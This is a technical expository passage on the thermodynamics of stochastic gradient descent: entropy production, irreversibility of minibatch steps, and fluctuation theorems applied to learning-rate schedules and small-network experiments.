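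Large training runs last a fixed number of steps and usually lower the learning rate η towards the end. This changes the update rule, so no single distribution is stationary throughout training. The distribution along a direction with curvature h can keep up with the change only if its relaxation time, 1/(ηh) steps, is short compared with the time over which η falls. In a run of 100,000 steps at η = 0.001, directions with curvature below 0.01 have relaxation times longer than the run, so they do not reach their stationary distribution even before η starts to fall. As η falls, relaxation times lengthen in every direction, and the flatter directions stop adjusting first.

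## How entropy production is defined along a training trajectory

When a steady state carries a current, the trajectory of the weights looks different in reverse, and entropy production measures how different. Its definition uses only the probabilities of individual steps, so it applies to any random process, including SGD. Taken literally, though, the definition gives infinity for almost every real training run. Researchers have removed the infinity in two ways, which yield different quantities that are both called entropy production.

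### The ratio of path probabilities

Suppose SGD has reached a stationary distribution P and passes through the points θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_ℓ in ℓ steps. Let p(θ→θ′) be the probability that one training step leads from θ to θ′. The probability of the path is P(θ₀) times the product of its step probabilities. The reverse path visits the same points in the opposite order, so its probability is P(θ_ℓ) times the product of the probabilities of the reversed steps. The entropy production of the path is

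σ = ln [probability of the path / probability of its reverse]

The probabilities of the forward and reverse paths both come from the same training rule. The reverse path is ordinary training that happens to pass through the same parameter values in the opposite order, not gradient ascent or unlearning.

On the three-state ring with the cycling rule, a clockwise hop has probability 0.60 and its reverse 0.30, so each clockwise hop adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to σ. Each anticlockwise hop subtracts 0.69, and staying put adds nothing. A full clockwise circuit adds 3 ln 2 = ln 8, the logarithm of the eightfold ratio from the Kolmogorov criterion. The average per step is (0.60 − 0.30) × 0.69 ≈ 0.21. Under the balanced rule, every term is zero.

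The entropy production σ of a single path can be negative, because a run sometimes takes several steps in a row in the less likely direction. The average of σ over paths is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of paths and the distribution of reversed paths, so it can't be negative. The average is zero only if every path is as likely as its reverse, which is detailed balance.

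### The system and its surroundings

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so σ splits into two terms:

σ = ln [P(θ₀)/P(θ_ℓ)] + Σₖ ln [p(θₖ→θₖ₊₁)/p(θₖ₊₁→θₖ)]

The term with P is the change in −ln P along the path, which physicists call the change in system entropy. Its average over many runs equals the change in the entropy of the distribution, which is zero in a stationary state. If the distribution is still changing, P(θ₀) refers to the starting distribution and P(θ_ℓ) to the final one. The sum over steps is the entropy that flows to the surroundings.

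For a particle in warm water, the entropy flow to the surroundings is the heat the water receives divided by the water's temperature. SGD with isotropic, constant noise and small steps follows the same rule, with the loss as the energy. Suppose the temperature T is 0.0005 and the loss falls by 0.001 along a path. The surroundings gain 0.001/0.0005 = 2 in entropy. In equilibrium, the path's endpoint is e² times as probable as its starting point, so the system term is −2 and the total, σ, is zero. Runs move downhill more readily than uphill, but they are at the bottom more often, and these two effects cancel.

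Nothing in SGD corresponds to the water. The randomness comes from the choice of training examples, which neither store energy nor change when the algorithm reads them. The flow to the surroundings is therefore the heat that an imaginary fluid would receive if its molecules caused the same random changes in the weights. The heat from the processors is unrelated to σ.

Uneven noise requires more than one fluid. In the two-weight example with the clockwise current, the curvatures are 1 and 3 and D/η is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The axes of this noise are the two diagonals, with temperature 1.5 along the one where both weights rise together and 0.5 along the one where one rises as the other falls. Because the loss has different curvatures along the two weights, it couples the diagonals and carries heat from the hot one to the cold one, on average η/4 per step in units of loss. The cold fluid gains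 entropy (η/4)/0.5 and the hot one loses (η/4)/1.5, so the net production is η/3 per step. If the two curvatures were equal, the diagonals would not be coupled and no heat would flow.

### The steady-state formula

For small steps and Gaussian noise with constant D, the contribution of each short movement dθ to the surroundings becomes −η∇L·D⁻¹dθ, with the gradient taken halfway along the movement. Writing P = exp(−Φ), the system contributes ∇Φ·dθ. The sum is

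σ = ∫ v·D⁻¹dθ, with v = D∇Φ − η∇L

Here v is the velocity of the circulating flow, which Chaudhari and Soatto call j. Adhikari and colleagues define entropy production for SGD by this integral. If D varies with θ, their v has the extra term −∇·D. The integral grows when a run moves with the flow and falls when it moves against it. The factor D⁻¹ gives the most weight to movement in directions where the noise is weak.

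Near a minimum, v is −CΣ⁻¹δ, with C the circulation matrix. A recorded run is a list of points, so Adhikari and colleagues replace the integral by a sum of v(θₖ)·D⁻¹(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ). They evaluate v at the start of each step instead of halfway, which makes no difference to the average here because the flow has zero divergence. The average per step is

⟨σ⟩/ℓ = −tr(CD⁻¹CΣ⁻¹)

This equals the average of v·D⁻¹v, the squared speed of the flow relative to the noise. The average is nonnegative despite the minus sign because C is antisymmetric, and it is zero only when C = 0.

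In the two-weight example, the matrices needed are

D⁻¹ = (1/η)[[4/3, −2/3], [−2/3, 4/3]] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/13)[[16, −12], [−12, 48]]

Multiplying out gives CD⁻¹C = −(η/12)[[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. Its product with Σ⁻¹ has trace −(η/12) × 4, so the mean entropy production is η/3 per step, which matches the heat calculation. At η = 0.03, the mean is 0.01 per step and the standard deviation of σ over a single step is about 0.14, so one step gives almost no evidence of the direction of time. Over 1,000 steps the mean total is 10, and a path with that total is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

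For any two weights with curvatures h₁ and h₂, and noise correlation ρ between the axes of the Hessian, the formula reduces to

⟨σ⟩/ℓ = η × (h₁ − h₂)²/(h₁ + h₂) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

Entropy production doesn't depend on the minibatch size, provided the minibatch is a small part of the data, because a larger minibatch scales down all the noise without changing its correlation. Larger minibatches don't bring plain SGD closer to equilibrium, as measured by either entropy production or the speed of rotation.

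The correlation ρ matters much more. With curvatures 1 and 3, the mean is 0.33η at ρ = 0.5, 4.3η at ρ = 0.9 and 49η at ρ = 0.99, although the flow never rotates faster than η√(h₁h₂) radians per step. Entropy production depends both on how fast the weights circulate and on how easily the noise could have pushed them the other way. At ρ = 1 with equal noise strengths, the noise always pushes both weights by the same amount, so only the pull of the loss changes the difference between them. On a reversed path, that difference would have to move against the pull with no noise to push it. This is impossible, so σ is infinite.

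### Steps that cannot be undone

SGD on a finite dataset has the same problem at nearly every step, even with one weight. Suppose the dataset has two examples with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², each minibatch contains one example, and η = 0.1. Each step moves θ to either 0.9θ + 0.1 or 0.9θ − 0.1. The weight can move from 0 to 0.1, but from 0.1 it can move only to 0.19 or −0.01. The return step has probability zero, so the ratio in the definition of σ is infinite.

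Undoing a step generally requires a minibatch whose gradient at the new point is exactly opposite to the gradient just used. A dataset has finitely many minibatches, so one like this almost never exists. Physicists call such a process absolutely irreversible, and Ziyin and colleagues conclude that standard stochastic thermodynamics offers little insight into SGD as it stands.

The infinite entropy production does not imply a strong current. If we replace the two possible kicks in the example with Gaussian noise of the same variance, the process becomes exactly reversible, so its entropy production is zero. Real minibatch steps can also be undone in special cases. With losses |θ − 1| and |θ + 1|, every step between −1 and 1 changes θ by +η or −η, so the next step can reverse it.

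Weight decay can make steps irreversible for a different reason, even when minibatch noise is Gaussian. Itin considers scale-invariant networks, whose gradients are always perpendicular to the weight vector w. Every SGD step from w to w′ therefore satisfies w·w′ = (1 − ηλ)|w|², where λ is the weight decay, whichever minibatch SGD draws. The earlier example step from (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.05), with ηλ = 0.01, satisfies this rule because both sides equal 0.99. For the return step, the left side is still 0.99 but the right side is 0.973, so no minibatch can produce it, and neither can any noise perpendicular to the weights. The forward–reverse divergence for such a network is infinite unless the length of the weight vector stays constant.

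### Gaussian noise in place of minibatch noise

Adhikari and colleagues avoid infinite entropy production by treating the minibatch noise as Gaussian, with the same covariance, 2D, as real minibatch noise. A Gaussian step can land anywhere, so every step has a possible reverse. This effectively replaces the set of points that SGD can reach with a smooth distribution.

This is more reasonable the more densely the points fill the cloud. The regression network had 7 parameters and drew minibatches of 10 from 200 examples. That gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible steps from each parameter setting, as many as a seven-dimensional grid with more than 200 points along each side. For the digit classifier, with 490 weights and minibatches of 100 from 60,000 images, the equivalent grid has only four or five points along each side. But the formula for σ uses only the mean and covariance of the noise, so matching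 those may be enough to get the average of σ right.

Entropy production is harder to define for a network with more parameters than training examples, because the noise vanishes in some directions and D has no inverse. Adhikari and colleagues leave out parameters that never affect the loss, but this isn't enough in general, because the noise can also vanish along combinations of parameters that individually affect the loss. For networks like Chaudhari and Soatto's small classifiers, where D has very low rank, the steady-state formula would either give an infinite value or have to leave out most of parameter space.

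### Virtual noise and four measures of irreversibility

Ziyin and colleagues instead keep the actual minibatch step and add a small amount of artificial Gaussian noise to it:

θ′ = θ − ηU(θ) + ε × (standard Gaussian noise)

Here U is the update direction, which for SGD is the gradient of the minibatch. They call the added noise virtual, because nobody adds it in training and its width ε goes to zero at the end of the calculation. With the noise present, a return step is possible but very improbable. For the step from θ to θ₊ = θ − ηU(θ), the logarithm of the forward-to-reverse ratio is

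η²|U(θ) + U(θ₊)|²/(2ε²)

For small η this is close to 2η²|U|²/ε². It still goes to infinity as ε shrinks, but always as 1/ε², so multiplying by ε² leaves a finite number, 2η²|U|². Ziyin and colleagues write this number as 8ηφ, which defines an irreversibility potential φ = (η/4)|U|². They start from a narrow Gaussian cloud of weights and shrink the virtual noise before they shrink the cloud, so the change in system entropy contributes nothing and the whole result is entropy flow to the virtual surroundings.

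They obtain the same potential to leading order from three calculations that do not involve probability. The first compares a step of size η with smooth descent over the same time. The second replaces each step with two half-sized steps, repeats the halving indefinitely, and adds up the corrections, which are η/8, η/16 and so on, times |U|², and sum to (η/4)|U|². The third takes one step forward, then one with the sign of η reversed, and measures how far the weights end up from where they began. Each calculation gives a force, and integrating that force along a line from the minimum gives a potential.

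When gradient descent on the loss ½θ² starts from θ = 1 with learning rate η = 0.1, one step takes θ to 0.9. A backward step from there takes it to 0.99, which is 0.01 short of its starting point.

| Measure | What it compares | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretisation error | One step and smooth descent | 0.0242 | 0.107 |
| Time renormalisation | One step and two half-steps | 0.0250 | 0.125 |
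| Time-reversal asymmetry | The start and the end of a forward–backward pair | 0.0250 | 0.125 |
| Virtual-noise entropy production | Forward and reverse probabilities | 0.0226 | 0.070 |
| Leading-order formula | (η/4)\|U\|² | 0.0250 | 0.125 |

Ziyin and colleagues made this comparison numerically for a quadratic loss with many weights. The four measures agreed at small learning rates and diverged at larger ones, though all of them rose with η. A quadratic loss satisfies every assumption of the proof, so the test confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about neural networks. The proof also requires the matrix of derivatives of U to be symmetric, which is always true for gradients but generally not for Adam's updates.

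### Two quantities with one name

The formula of Adhikari and colleagues measures currents, and the potential φ measures the size of the updates. Full-batch gradient descent has no randomness and no stationary current, but φ is positive until it reaches the minimum. In the two-weight example at η = 0.03, the mean entropy production with correlated noise is 0.01 per step. It falls to zero if the noise in the two weights becomes independent while the noise strength along each weight stays the same. The average of φ is 1.03 in both cases, because the mean squared update depends on those strengths and not on the correlation.

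| Process | Exact ratio on a finite dataset | Gaussian noise, mean σ per step | Mean of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, correlated noise | Infinite | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| Stationary, independent noise | Infinite | 0 | 1.03 |
| Full-batch descent towards a minimum | Infinite | Undefined, since D = 0 | Positive |
| At rest at a minimum that fits every example | 0 | Undefined, since D = 0 | 0 |

σ and φ also have different units. Adhikari and colleagues define σ as the logarithm of a probability ratio, while φ has the units of the loss. Converting φ to an entropy requires multiplying it by 8η/ε², and ε is arbitrary, so a large φ can't be evidence for a nonequilibrium steady state.

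### Does training prefer low entropy production?

Finite steps add the term φ = (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss, and φ is proportional to the entropy production with virtual noise. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that training is biased toward trajectories that produce entropy slowly, which they call a principle of minimal dissipation.

When different weights give the same loss, φ can favour some over others. In the network that predicts uwx, the weights u = 2, w = 0.5 and the weights u = w = 1 give the same predictions. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to uw, the squared update is g²(u² + w²), which is 4.25g² for the unequal pair and 2g² for the equal one. The gradient of φ pushes the weights towards equality at the rate η²g², which is the rate in the law of balance. Ziyin and colleagues prove more generally that φ usually breaks symmetries that rescale the weights, because rescaling changes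 the length of the update, and so selects a particular scale. φ preserves rotation symmetries because rotations leave that length unchanged.

Still, the preference follows from the known analysis of finite steps, and calling φ an entropy production interprets it without adding a new force. The added term is small compared with L when η is small, so training follows a steep slope even though the updates there are large. In the two-weight example, φ is the same with and without a current, so minimising it gives no reason to expect the current to shrink.

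The term also has the wrong sign for the fluctuations around a single minimum. Itin shows that, for small steps and Gaussian noise, the stationary distribution along one axis of a quadratic loss is the Gibbs distribution of L − (η/4)|∇L|². The version with a plus sign describes the average path. For a curvature of 1 and η = 0.5, overshooting makes the stationary variance a third larger than continuous-time theory predicts. A Gibbs distribution for L + (η/4)|∇L|² at the same temperature would make it a fifth smaller than that prediction.

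The main experimental support comes from the small transformer that learned to reverse sequences and made smaller updates after its learning rate rose. Ziyin and colleagues plotted the squared change in the weights divided by η, which equals η|U|², or 4φ. They ran each schedule, including one with a constant rate, for 2,000 steps with three random seeds. If |U|² had stayed the same, a fivefold rise in η would have raised the plotted quantity fivefold. It ended up lower at the larger rate, so |U|² must have fallen by more than a factor of five relative to the constant schedule. They also ran a recurrent network on the same task and report that the nonlinear models behaved alike.

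The result matches the principle's prediction, but other explanations also fit. Adam divides each update by a running average of past gradient sizes, which at the setting used covers about 1,000 steps, as many as remained in training after the change. A burst of large gradients just after the learning rate rose would therefore have kept later updates small, even if the network had not moved to a quieter region. A network that learns faster at the higher rate would also have smaller gradients because its loss is lower. Using plain SGD would remove the effect of the running average, and comparing the schedules at equal loss would control for learning speed.

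### A lower bound from pairs of weights

Itin takes another approach and bounds the irreversibility from below, without modelling the noise. He reuses the observable A from his test on pairs of positions, a measure of how the curvature changes along a step. It changes sign when the two positions swap places. Let π be the distribution of consecutive pairs (θ, θ′) and πᴿ the distribution of the same pairs in reversed order. Itin proves that

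KL(π‖πᴿ) ≥ 2(E A)²/E A²

where E denotes an average over pairs. The proof uses only the change of sign. Because A is antisymmetric, its mean under πᴿ is −E A, so E A is half the difference between its two means. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns that difference into a minimum size for the divergence.

Any other antisymmetric quantity also gives a bound. On the ring, we can score a clockwise hop as +1, an anticlockwise hop as −1 and no hop as 0. Under the cycling rule, the mean score is 0.3 and the mean squared score is 0.9, so the bound is 2 × 0.09/0.9 = 0.20, just under the true value of 0.21. The bound never exceeds 2, however irreversible the process, because the square of a mean is at most the mean of the square.

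For a stationary Markov chain, the divergence between π and πᴿ is the mean entropy production per step. The optimizer for Itin's image networks averaged past gradients, so the next position depends on a stored gradient as well as the present weights. The divergence describes only the positions. Defining entropy production for the full optimizer would require a rule for how the stored gradient changes when time reverses. Without averaging, the bound would hold but be uninformative for these scale-invariant networks, because the divergence is infinite.

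He ran 12 networks on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, all with an averaging parameter of 0.9, and measured the curvature at both ends of sampled steps. The mean of A was negative in 23 of the 24 runs, so the curvature usually fell along a step. In a thin ResNet-18 with smooth activations and ηλ = 0.001, the average fall was about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. Among runs where the mean differed clearly from zero and no channels had collapsed, the estimated bound was 0.07 to 0.22 per step on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 to 0.54 on CIFAR-100. The 95% lower confidence limits were 0.01 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 to 0.26 on CIFAR-100.

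A divergence of 0.2 means that a pair of consecutive weight vectors is on average about 1.2 times as likely in its true order as in the reverse order. Ten pairs taken far apart in the run would together be about seven times as likely in their true order. Training is far more irreversible per step here than in the two-weight example at η = 0.03. Itin measured this divergence in networks of realistic design, though with at most 176,178 parameters.

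Slow drift, which also makes the mean of A nonzero, may account for some of this. On CIFAR-100, networks with ReLU activations were still moving into sharper regions after 400,000 steps, so Itin reran all the CIFAR-100 settings for 2 million steps. In the longer runs, several measures of curvature and gradient size still rose by a median of 4% to 19% over the measurement window.

The mean of A can also be nonzero without a current like the one in the two-weight example. Finite steps can make a process irreversible even when the corresponding diffusion equation is in equilibrium, as earlier work cited by Itin shows for standard numerical schemes. In small teacher–student networks, where he could calculate the loss exactly, the mean of A differed from zero by at least 13 standard errors in every run. The bound was only 0.00008 to 0.03 per step in the runs with averaged gradients. Part of the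 asymmetry there came from the changing length of the weight vectors, not from the shape of the loss. With a narrow activation function and long gradient averaging, the mean of A was positive, whereas it was negative in the image networks. Itin leaves open what determines the sign.

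## Which fluctuation theorems hold for any training setup

The definition of σ as the logarithm of a ratio of path probabilities determines some of its statistics. The resulting identities, called fluctuation theorems, hold for any loss, batch size or number of parameters if certain conditions are met, because their proofs use little more than the fact that probabilities add up to one. Real minibatch steps break the most basic of these conditions. Researchers have tested the theorems on small networks trained with real minibatches, using a formula for σ that assumes Gaussian noise. Where that assumption is accurate, it guarantees most of the agreement with the theorems, so the tests are weaker evidence for a current than they appear.

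### The integral theorem and the second law

Let P be the probability that training follows a given path. Let R be the probability that a reverse run follows the same path backwards. The reverse run starts from the final distribution and applies the same training rules in the opposite order. By definition, exp(−σ) = R/P, so averaging over paths gives

⟨exp(−σ)⟩ = Σ P × (R/P) = Σ R = 1

The factors of P cancel and leave the total probability of all reverse paths. This is the integral fluctuation theorem. The factors cancel only where P is positive, so the sum covers every reverse path only if every path that is possible backwards is also possible forwards. Gaussian noise guarantees this.

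On the three-state ring with the cycling rule, exp(−σ) is 1/2 for a clockwise hop (probability 0.60), 2 for an anticlockwise hop (probability 0.30), and 1 for staying put (probability 0.10). Its average is 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.

The proof doesn't need a stationary state. Suppose a chain with two states, A and B, hops from either state to the other with probability 0.25 per step, and that 80% of runs start in A. After one step, 65% are in A. The four possible paths have these values of σ:

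| Path | Probability | σ | Probability × exp(−σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.4875 |
| A to B | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.0875 |
| B to A | 0.05 | −1.18 | 0.1625 |
| B to B | 0.15 | −0.56 | 0.2625 |

The last column adds up to 1, although the chain is still on its way to a 50–50 split.

The second law follows from the integral theorem because exp(−x) is convex. By Jensen's inequality, 1 = ⟨exp(−σ)⟩ ≥ exp(−⟨σ⟩), so ⟨σ⟩ cannot be negative. The integral theorem is stronger than the second law because it also limits the probability of paths with very negative σ. For example, exp(−σ) exceeds e¹⁰ on every path with σ below −10, and its average over all paths is 1, so those paths have a total probability less than e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000.

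### The detailed theorem

Once training has reached its stationary distribution and the rule no longer changes, the reverse run is just ordinary training. Reversing a path with entropy production s then gives another path of the same ensemble with entropy production −s, and the original is eˢ times as likely. Adding up all the paths with σ = s gives the detailed fluctuation theorem:

Prob(−s)/Prob(s) = exp(−s)

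Over two steps of the cycling ring, σ equals 2 ln 2 with probability 0.36 and −2 ln 2 with probability 0.09, so the negative value is 1/4 as likely. It equals ln 2 with probability 0.12 and −ln 2 with probability 0.06, so the negative value is 1/2 as likely. Multiplying the detailed theorem by Prob(s) and summing over s gives the integral theorem, so the detailed theorem also implies the second law.

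The detailed theorem also requires stronger conditions than the integral theorem. In the two-state chain above, none of the four values of σ is the negative of another, so the detailed theorem fails completely while the integral theorem holds exactly. A changing learning rate causes a similar problem. The reverse of a run with a decaying learning rate is a run with a rising one, so the numerator and denominator of the ratio come from different training schedules.

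### When the learning rate changes

A run with a changing learning rate produces entropy in two ways. Currents produce it even at fixed settings, and every change of setting produces more while the weights adjust to the new stationary distribution. Physicists call these parts housekeeping and excess entropy production. For a step from θ to θ′ under a rule with stationary distribution p*, the housekeeping part is

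ln [p*(θ) p(θ→θ′)] − ln [p*(θ′) p(θ′→θ)]

and the excess part is the rest of σ. Under detailed balance the housekeeping part is zero. In a stationary state at a fixed learning rate the excess part is zero, so σ is all housekeeping.

Each part obeys its own integral theorem. For the housekeeping part, the average of exp(−σ) over the next step from θ is the sum over θ′ of p*(θ′)p(θ′→θ)/p*(θ). Stationarity makes the numerators add up to p*(θ), so the average is 1 for every θ. Murashita, Funo and Ueda (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Equalities in Absolutely Irreversible Processes*, note that all these theorems come from the same argument with different choices of the process that supplies R.

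The excess theorem, also known as the Hatano–Sasa relation, is the fluctuation theorem most relevant to learning-rate schedules. Hack, Gottwald and Braun (2022), in *Jarzyski's equality and Crooks' fluctuation theorem for general Markov chains*, proved essentially the same relation in terms of work and free energy. In physics, Jarzynski's equality applies to a system that starts in equilibrium while someone changes its energy function. The average of exp(−(W − ΔF)/T) is then 1, where W is the work done, ΔF the change in free energy and T the temperature. Hack and colleagues start from the Markov chain instead. They define the energy at each step as minus the logarithm of that step's stationary distribution, and work as the change in this energy, at a fixed state, when the chain's transition rule changes.

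We can understand their version by giving each run a weight that starts at 1. When the rule changes from one with stationary distribution p₁ to one with stationary distribution p₂, we multiply the weight by p₂(θ)/p₁(θ). If the weighted runs were distributed as p₁, they are now distributed as p₂, and the next step leaves that distribution unchanged. The average weight therefore stays at 1 through any schedule, and each run's final weight is exp(−(W − ΔF)/T).

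The conditions are mild. Every state must be reachable from every other under each rule, and the starting distribution must give every state some probability. Detailed balance is not required, so currents are allowed. Hack and colleagues prove the result for finitely many states and explain that the proof carries over to continuous states if densities replace probabilities.

For SGD near a minimum, the variance of the weights is proportional to the learning rate when steps are small. Halving the learning rate after the weights have settled then gives an average (W − ΔF)/T of 0.15 for each parameter direction. Reaching the same final rate in ten smaller cuts, with time to settle after each, lowers this average to 0.012. A slow schedule dissipates less, as in ordinary thermodynamics, but the average of exp(−(W − ΔF)/T) is 1 for both schedules.

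Using the training loss L as the energy is a much stronger assumption, because it requires the stationary distribution to be the Gibbs distribution for L at every setting. SGD satisfies this only when the noise is isotropic and constant.

Crooks' theorem, the work version of the detailed theorem, compares the probability of work w in a run with the probability of −w in its time reversal. For the theorem to hold, Hack and colleagues require detailed balance at every step and a start from the stationary distribution of the first step. Their three-state example shows that the second requirement matters. Suppose a run starts with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and its only step has the stationary distribution 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The run does zero work with probability 0.5. The reverse run starts in the step's stationary distribution, so it always does zero work. Crooks' theorem predicts a ratio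 of 1 between these probabilities, but the actual ratio is 0.5. In training, one remedy is to record some steps at the initial learning rate before the schedule begins.

A more general version of Crooks' theorem holds without detailed balance, but it replaces the time reversal with an artificial process with reversed currents. Near a minimum with a nonzero current, the drift of that process is not the gradient of any function, so plain SGD cannot produce it on any loss.

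The table gives the position for SGD with Gaussian noise.

| Theorem | Extra conditions | Fixed learning rate | Changing learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral, total σ | None | Holds from any start | Holds, with the schedule reversed in R |
| Detailed, total σ | Stationary start, constant rule | Holds once training has settled | Generally fails |
| Integral, housekeeping | A stationary distribution for each rule | Holds at every step | Holds at every step |
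| Integral, excess | A stationary distribution for each rule | Trivial once training has settled | Holds |
| Jarzynski, with L as the energy | Gibbs distribution for L | Isotropic, constant noise only | Isotropic, constant noise only |
| Crooks | Detailed balance, stationary start | Trivial | Only without currents |

### Tests on two small networks

Adhikari and colleagues tested the theorems for total σ at a fixed learning rate, on the seven-parameter regression network and the linear digit classifier whose currents they had measured. They cut the long simulated runs, in which each step used a fresh minibatch, into stationary pieces of one to three steps and calculated σ for each piece from the flow v near the minimum. The average of exp(−σ) was within 0.02% of 1 for the regression network and within 2% for the classifier. For the regression network only, they also checked that the ratio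 of the frequency of −σ to that of σ matched exp(−σ), which it did within the error bars. In both networks, the mean of σ grew with the length of the pieces as their formula predicted.

These results look like strong support for a nonequilibrium steady state. But under the assumptions behind the formula for v, the average is exactly 1 at each step, whatever the starting point. Let δ = θ − θ₀ be the displacement from the minimum. One step of SGD with linear drift and constant Gaussian noise moves the weights by Δθ = −ηHδ + ξ, where ξ has covariance 2D. The flow is v = DΣ⁻¹δ − ηHδ, so the drift −ηHδ equals v − DΣ⁻¹δ. Substituting this into the formula for one step gives

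σ = v·D⁻¹Δθ = v·D⁻¹v − v·Σ⁻¹δ + v·D⁻¹ξ

The flow is also v = −CΣ⁻¹δ. Writing u for Σ⁻¹δ, the middle term is v·u = −uᵀCu. The matrix C is antisymmetric, so the contributions from each pair of weights cancel and the term is zero. Call the remaining constant s = v·D⁻¹v. For a given starting point, σ is then a Gaussian variable with mean s and variance 2s. The average of exp(−x) for a Gaussian is exp(−mean + variance/2), so

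⟨exp(−σ)⟩ = exp(−s + s) = 1

Over several steps, averaging over the last step first, then the one before it, and so on, gives 1 again.

The average is therefore 1 for any distribution of starting points, whether or not the run is stationary, and even at a learning rate so high that training diverges. The single-step detailed theorem needs no further assumptions. For a Gaussian with mean s and variance 2s, the density at −σ divided by the density at +σ is exactly exp(−σ). This ratio doesn't depend on s, so it still holds after averaging over any distribution of starting points. Only the pieces of two or three steps could test anything further, and the weights barely move in so few steps at a small learning rate.

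A quantity unrelated to currents can satisfy the same theorems. For example, a single weight on a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise has no current in the diffusion approximation. Replacing v in the formula with the whole drift, −ηhδ, where h is the curvature, still gives a Gaussian quantity whose variance is twice its mean. It therefore satisfies the integral theorem and the single-step detailed theorem exactly.

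The tests check the model of a single step, that is, whether the average step equals −ηHδ and whether the noise has the assumed covariance and is close enough to Gaussian. If the true noise covariance is 10% larger than assumed, the average of exp(−σ) shifts by about 0.1⟨σ⟩. In the two-weight example at η = 0.03, ⟨σ⟩ is 0.01 per step, so the shift is 0.1%. That would be detectable at the regression network's accuracy of 0.02% but not at the classifier's 2%. The average is less sensitive to the shape of the noise. If σ in the same example had a skewness of 0.3, the shift would be about 0.014%.

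The direction of time matters, because feeding the recorded steps into the formula backwards would give an average of about 1 + 2⟨σ⟩ when σ is small. So a correct result confirms that the weights drift as the theory assumes, and the current can be calculated from that drift. The swept area is more direct evidence of a current.

### Rare trajectories and large networks

Long trajectories or large networks would provide a more demanding test, but the average of exp(−σ) then becomes impractical to measure. Suppose that over many steps σ is approximately Gaussian with mean μ. The integral theorem then requires its variance to be 2μ. Most of the average comes from paths with σ near −μ, where exp(−σ) is large, but these paths lie √(2μ) standard deviations below the mean, so they are rare when μ is large. The variance of exp(−σ) is e^(2μ) − 1, so estimating the average with a standard error of 2%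 takes about 2,500 × (e^(2μ) − 1) independent paths.

| Mean of σ | Steps in the two-weight example, η = 0.03 | Share of paths with σ < 0 | Paths needed for 2% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 47% | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 24% | 16,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 55 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3 in 10 million | 7 × 10⁴⁶ |

With too few paths, the sample usually contains none of the dominant ones, so the estimate comes out well below 1, which would look like a violation of the theorem. The longest simulations by Adhikari and colleagues ran for about 100 million steps. Even if each step counted as an independent path, that would be enough only for means up to about 5.

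Entropy production also adds up over directions in parameter space. Ten thousand independent pairs of weights like the one in the example would produce 100 per step, so even the one-step average would be impractical to estimate. The agreement is looser for the digit classifier, which has 490 weights, than for the regression network, which has seven. This may be an early sign of the same problem, although a less accurate noise model could also explain it.

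The same difficulty arises in training energy-based models, which assign an energy to each possible image or data point. In *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality*, Carbone, Hua and colleagues (2023) move a set of simulated samples by noisy gradient steps while the energy function changes during training. Each sample carries a Jarzynski factor, and these factors correct exactly for the finite step size and for samples that lag behind the changing model. As training continues, a few samples' factors come to make up most of the total. Carbone and colleagues therefore track the effective share of samples, which is the squared mean of the factors divided by their mean square. In the Gaussian case above, this share equals e^(−2μ), or 14% at a mean of 1 and 0.0045% at a mean of 5. When the share falls below a threshold, they copy samples in proportion to their factors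 and reset the factors to 1.

Carbone and colleagues applied the equality to generated samples, not to the fluctuations of a network's parameters under SGD. Copying would also do little for the tests above, because it replaces one long average with a product of averages over short stretches. For Adhikari and colleagues' σ, the noise model already makes each short average equal to 1.

### When steps cannot be undone

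On a finite dataset, the theorems for total σ lose their usual form because SGD can almost never step back to where it came from. Murashita and colleagues worked out what replaces the integral theorem in such cases. Let λ be the probability that the reverse run follows a path that the forward run could never take. These paths are missing from the forward average, so

⟨exp(−σ)⟩ = 1 − λ and ⟨σ⟩ ≥ −ln(1 − λ)

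Their standard example is a gas of one particle. A wall confines the particle to the left half of a box until someone removes it. In the reverse process, the particle starts anywhere in the box and someone puts the wall back. Half the time, the particle ends up on the right, where no forward path begins, so λ is 1/2 and the mean entropy production is at least ln 2.

In a stationary state, λ is also the share of ordinary paths whose reverse is impossible. Suppose the three-state ring hops clockwise with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. Staying put has σ = 0, so e^(−σ) = 1, and a hop has infinite σ, so e^(−σ) = 0. The one-step average of e^(−σ) is therefore 0.1, which matches 1 − λ because λ = 0.9.

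For SGD with a finite dataset, the return step is usually impossible from every point, so λ = 1 and the corrected theorem reduces to 0 = 0. This is true but doesn't constrain training. The virtual noise that Ziyin and colleagues add to each step makes the average of e^(−σ) equal 1 again for any noise width ε above zero. But for the gradient step from θ = 1 to θ = 0.9 on the loss ½θ², the mean of σ is about 180 at ε = 0.01, so nobody could measure that average.

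The excess theorem still holds because it doesn't use the probability of a reverse step. For example, it holds on the one-way ring, where every state can still be reached from every other. For SGD, the remaining requirement is that the stationary distributions before and after a change of learning rate cover the same region.

This can fail on very small datasets. With the two losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)² and minibatches of one example, a learning rate above 0.5 confines the weight in the long run to a Cantor set, which has gaps at every scale. If the two rates are η = 0.6 and η = 0.7, a run that has settled at either rate has zero probability of being on the other rate's set. The factor p₂/p₁ is then zero for every run, and so is the average. Larger datasets have many more possible minibatches, which makes such gaps less likely to matter, but Hack and colleagues' proof does not settle the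 question for real networks.

### Bounds on speed and precision

Other thermodynamic laws sharpen the second law by putting a positive number in place of zero. *Speed limits* bound how fast a distribution can change for a given amount of entropy production. For a diffusion with the same constant D in every direction, the time τ to move from one distribution to another satisfies

τ ≥ (distance)² / (D × ⟨σ⟩)

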